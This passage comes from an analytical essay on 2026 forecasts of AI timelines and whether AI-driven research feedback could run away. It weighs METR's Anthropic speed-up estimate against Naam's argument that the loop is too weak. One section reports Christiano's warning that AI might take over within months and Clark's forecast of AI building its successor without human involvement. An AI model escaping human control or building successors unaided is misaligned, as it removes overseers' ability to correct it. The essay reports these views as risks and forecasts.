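In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reversed about a year and a half of that in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but shortened their estimate to 4 to 4.5 months because of METR's revised tasks and several new models. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

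By August the group trusted time horizons less. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the part of this multiple above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of 20 times. The part above 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027.

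All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But he supplied the guesses for all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds.

### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their next forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they urge companies to slow down or pause. If companies did so and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

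The new forecast rests mainly on an estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. By METR's figures, Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Since 80% of the added 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

By the same arithmetic, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.24 to 2.6. The low end is about what some people already expected, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. A result at the low end should therefore hardly have changed anyone's forecast, while one at the high end would justify even earlier dates than the group chose.

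Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of getting from the speed-up to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's benefit to research per index point | July or December 2027 |
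| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the first row relies on a small and unusual set of simulations. In the median run of that set, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method is evidence against that. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Brendan Halstead cited in August, are more favourable, putting Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research choices with checkable outcomes. Lifland and colleagues also found that the model's dates moved later when they required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

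The remaining methods give dates within about a year of each other, but they rely on much the same evidence from Anthropic. If METR has misjudged AI's share of the acceleration, most of these dates will be too early.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

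### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist who is usually optimistic about new technology, reached nearly the opposite conclusion six weeks before METR's report. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

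Cunningham and colleagues' test requires the responses around the loop to multiply to more than 1. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak has a product of 0.1 to 0.2. A discovery that doubles efficiency would then lead to another 0.1 to 0.2 of a doubling, and each later round would add a tenth to a fifth as much as the one before. In total, feedback would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

One can derive a product of that size from figures in Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That is about seven doublings of AI activity for two thirds of a doubling of experiments, so each doubling of activity brought roughly 7% more experiments, a response of 0.1. If doubling AI's efficiency doubles its activity, the product is 0.1 with a return to research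 of 1, making the loop ten times too weak, and 0.2 with a return of 2, making it five times too weak. This is a reconstruction, and Naam's own calibration may have more steps.

Counting experiments understates the loop's strength because the number of experiments depends on chips. If an AI chose each experiment twice as well, a laboratory would learn twice as much from the same number of experiments. Token use overstates the loop's strength because it rises when agents do low-value work or check each other's output. Cunningham and colleagues instead used Anthropic's staff reports and found a gain of about 9% per index point, when the loop needed about 15%. That gives a product of nearly 0.6, so doubling the loop's strength would be more than enough to meet the requirement.

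METR's report provides a third way to measure the response, using the pace of progress itself. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and better methods had supplied half of the old pace, then methods must be improving 2.4 times as fast. If Anthropic's index rose by about 20 points over the same period, research sped up by about 4.5% per point, which gives a product of about 0.3. Some of the extra research effort probably duplicated other work. With λ at 0.6, effort would have had to rise 4.3-fold to produce the same speedup, and the product would be about 0.5.

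On these rough numbers, the loop is two to four times too weak to sustain itself, instead of five to ten. METR's report therefore undermines Naam's estimate of the gap and his September claim that there was no sign of acceleration. It doesn't overturn his conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. The result averages over a year in which AI's help was growing, so the loop may have been stronger by the end of that year.

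In November, Naam accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but attributed much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cited the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports the related objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its capabilities. METR's report doesn't settle this, because its finding about training compute leaves out compute for experiments.

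### What the dates refer to

Several other forecasters revised their views or restated them in 2026, and each had a different event in mind.

Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and now sits on OpenAI's board. In November he warned, speaking for himself, that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government in six months. He was warning about a risk rather than giving a central forecast, and his warning concerns control over AI rather than its level of skill. It is compatible with his older view, which was about whether fast growth would start suddenly, not when. Most people who worry about such disasters still expect them to be years away.

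In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*.

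Ege Erdil, who led the study of returns to research in chess programs and other software, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in late November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 poll of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests.

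| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI alone beats the best human research team without AI | likely in 2027, with no slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | AI can build its successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
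| Erdil | An explosion yields AI better than any human expert | 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens this century |

The panel's date, in the last row, is two decades later than those in the first rows, even though its event should be slightly easier to reach. An AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would presumably beat the 90th percentile of professionals at almost all desk jobs. Timing explains part of the gap, since the panel answered before METR's report and before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The word "every" may explain some more, because a single occupation where AI lags is enough to delay the panel's event.

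### The assumptions behind the disagreements

Patel's argument depends on AI research being like mathematics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him as saying that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and wide knowledge and has answers that someone can check. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and never resting, would do about 50 times as much work a week.

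The value of those 50 weeks of work depends on how much compute the research needs. Running a proof checker takes very little, but testing a training method can tie up thousands of chips. With experiment compute fixed and equal weights on compute and labour, 50 times the labour would multiply research effort by about 3.4 if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.7, by about 7 if σ is 1, and by about 16 if σ is 2. Someone as optimistic as Patel about AI's abilities could therefore still expect only a modest speed-up.

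Naam and the optimists also disagree about λ, the benefit of adding researchers. Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is a λ of about 1.4. The growth model normally caps λ at 1. From experiments with teams of AI agents, he concludes that extra agents finish more work but add little ability to solve harder problems, with gains that grow logarithmically or more slowly. If he is right, r would keep falling as the AI workforce grew, and no number of copies would sustain an explosion. A run of around 10,000 agents did solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, but as Naam says, the number of agents doesn't show how much each one added. Garicano and Imas also emphasise diminishing returns. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each unit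 of progress takes more effort than the last.

A third dispute concerns benchmarks. Naam calculates that, on the companies' own work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap would also matter less than it seems, because it amounts to five doublings of task length, or a year and a half at the latest reported rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, as OpenAI's figures for June to October suggest. The November forecast relies less on time horizons than its predecessors did, but METR's speed-up still comes from an index of well-specified tasks.

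Forecasters also mean different things by full automation. In the November forecast, a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This comparison leaves out people working with AI. They might still be useful for directing it, so a company could pass this milestone and keep its researchers. Clark's milestone requires no human involvement but sets no minimum speed, so an AI that took five years to build its successor would meet it. Naam reminds the forecasters that even full automation need not bring acceleration, though the AI Futures Project's own median simulation in December had already implied this.
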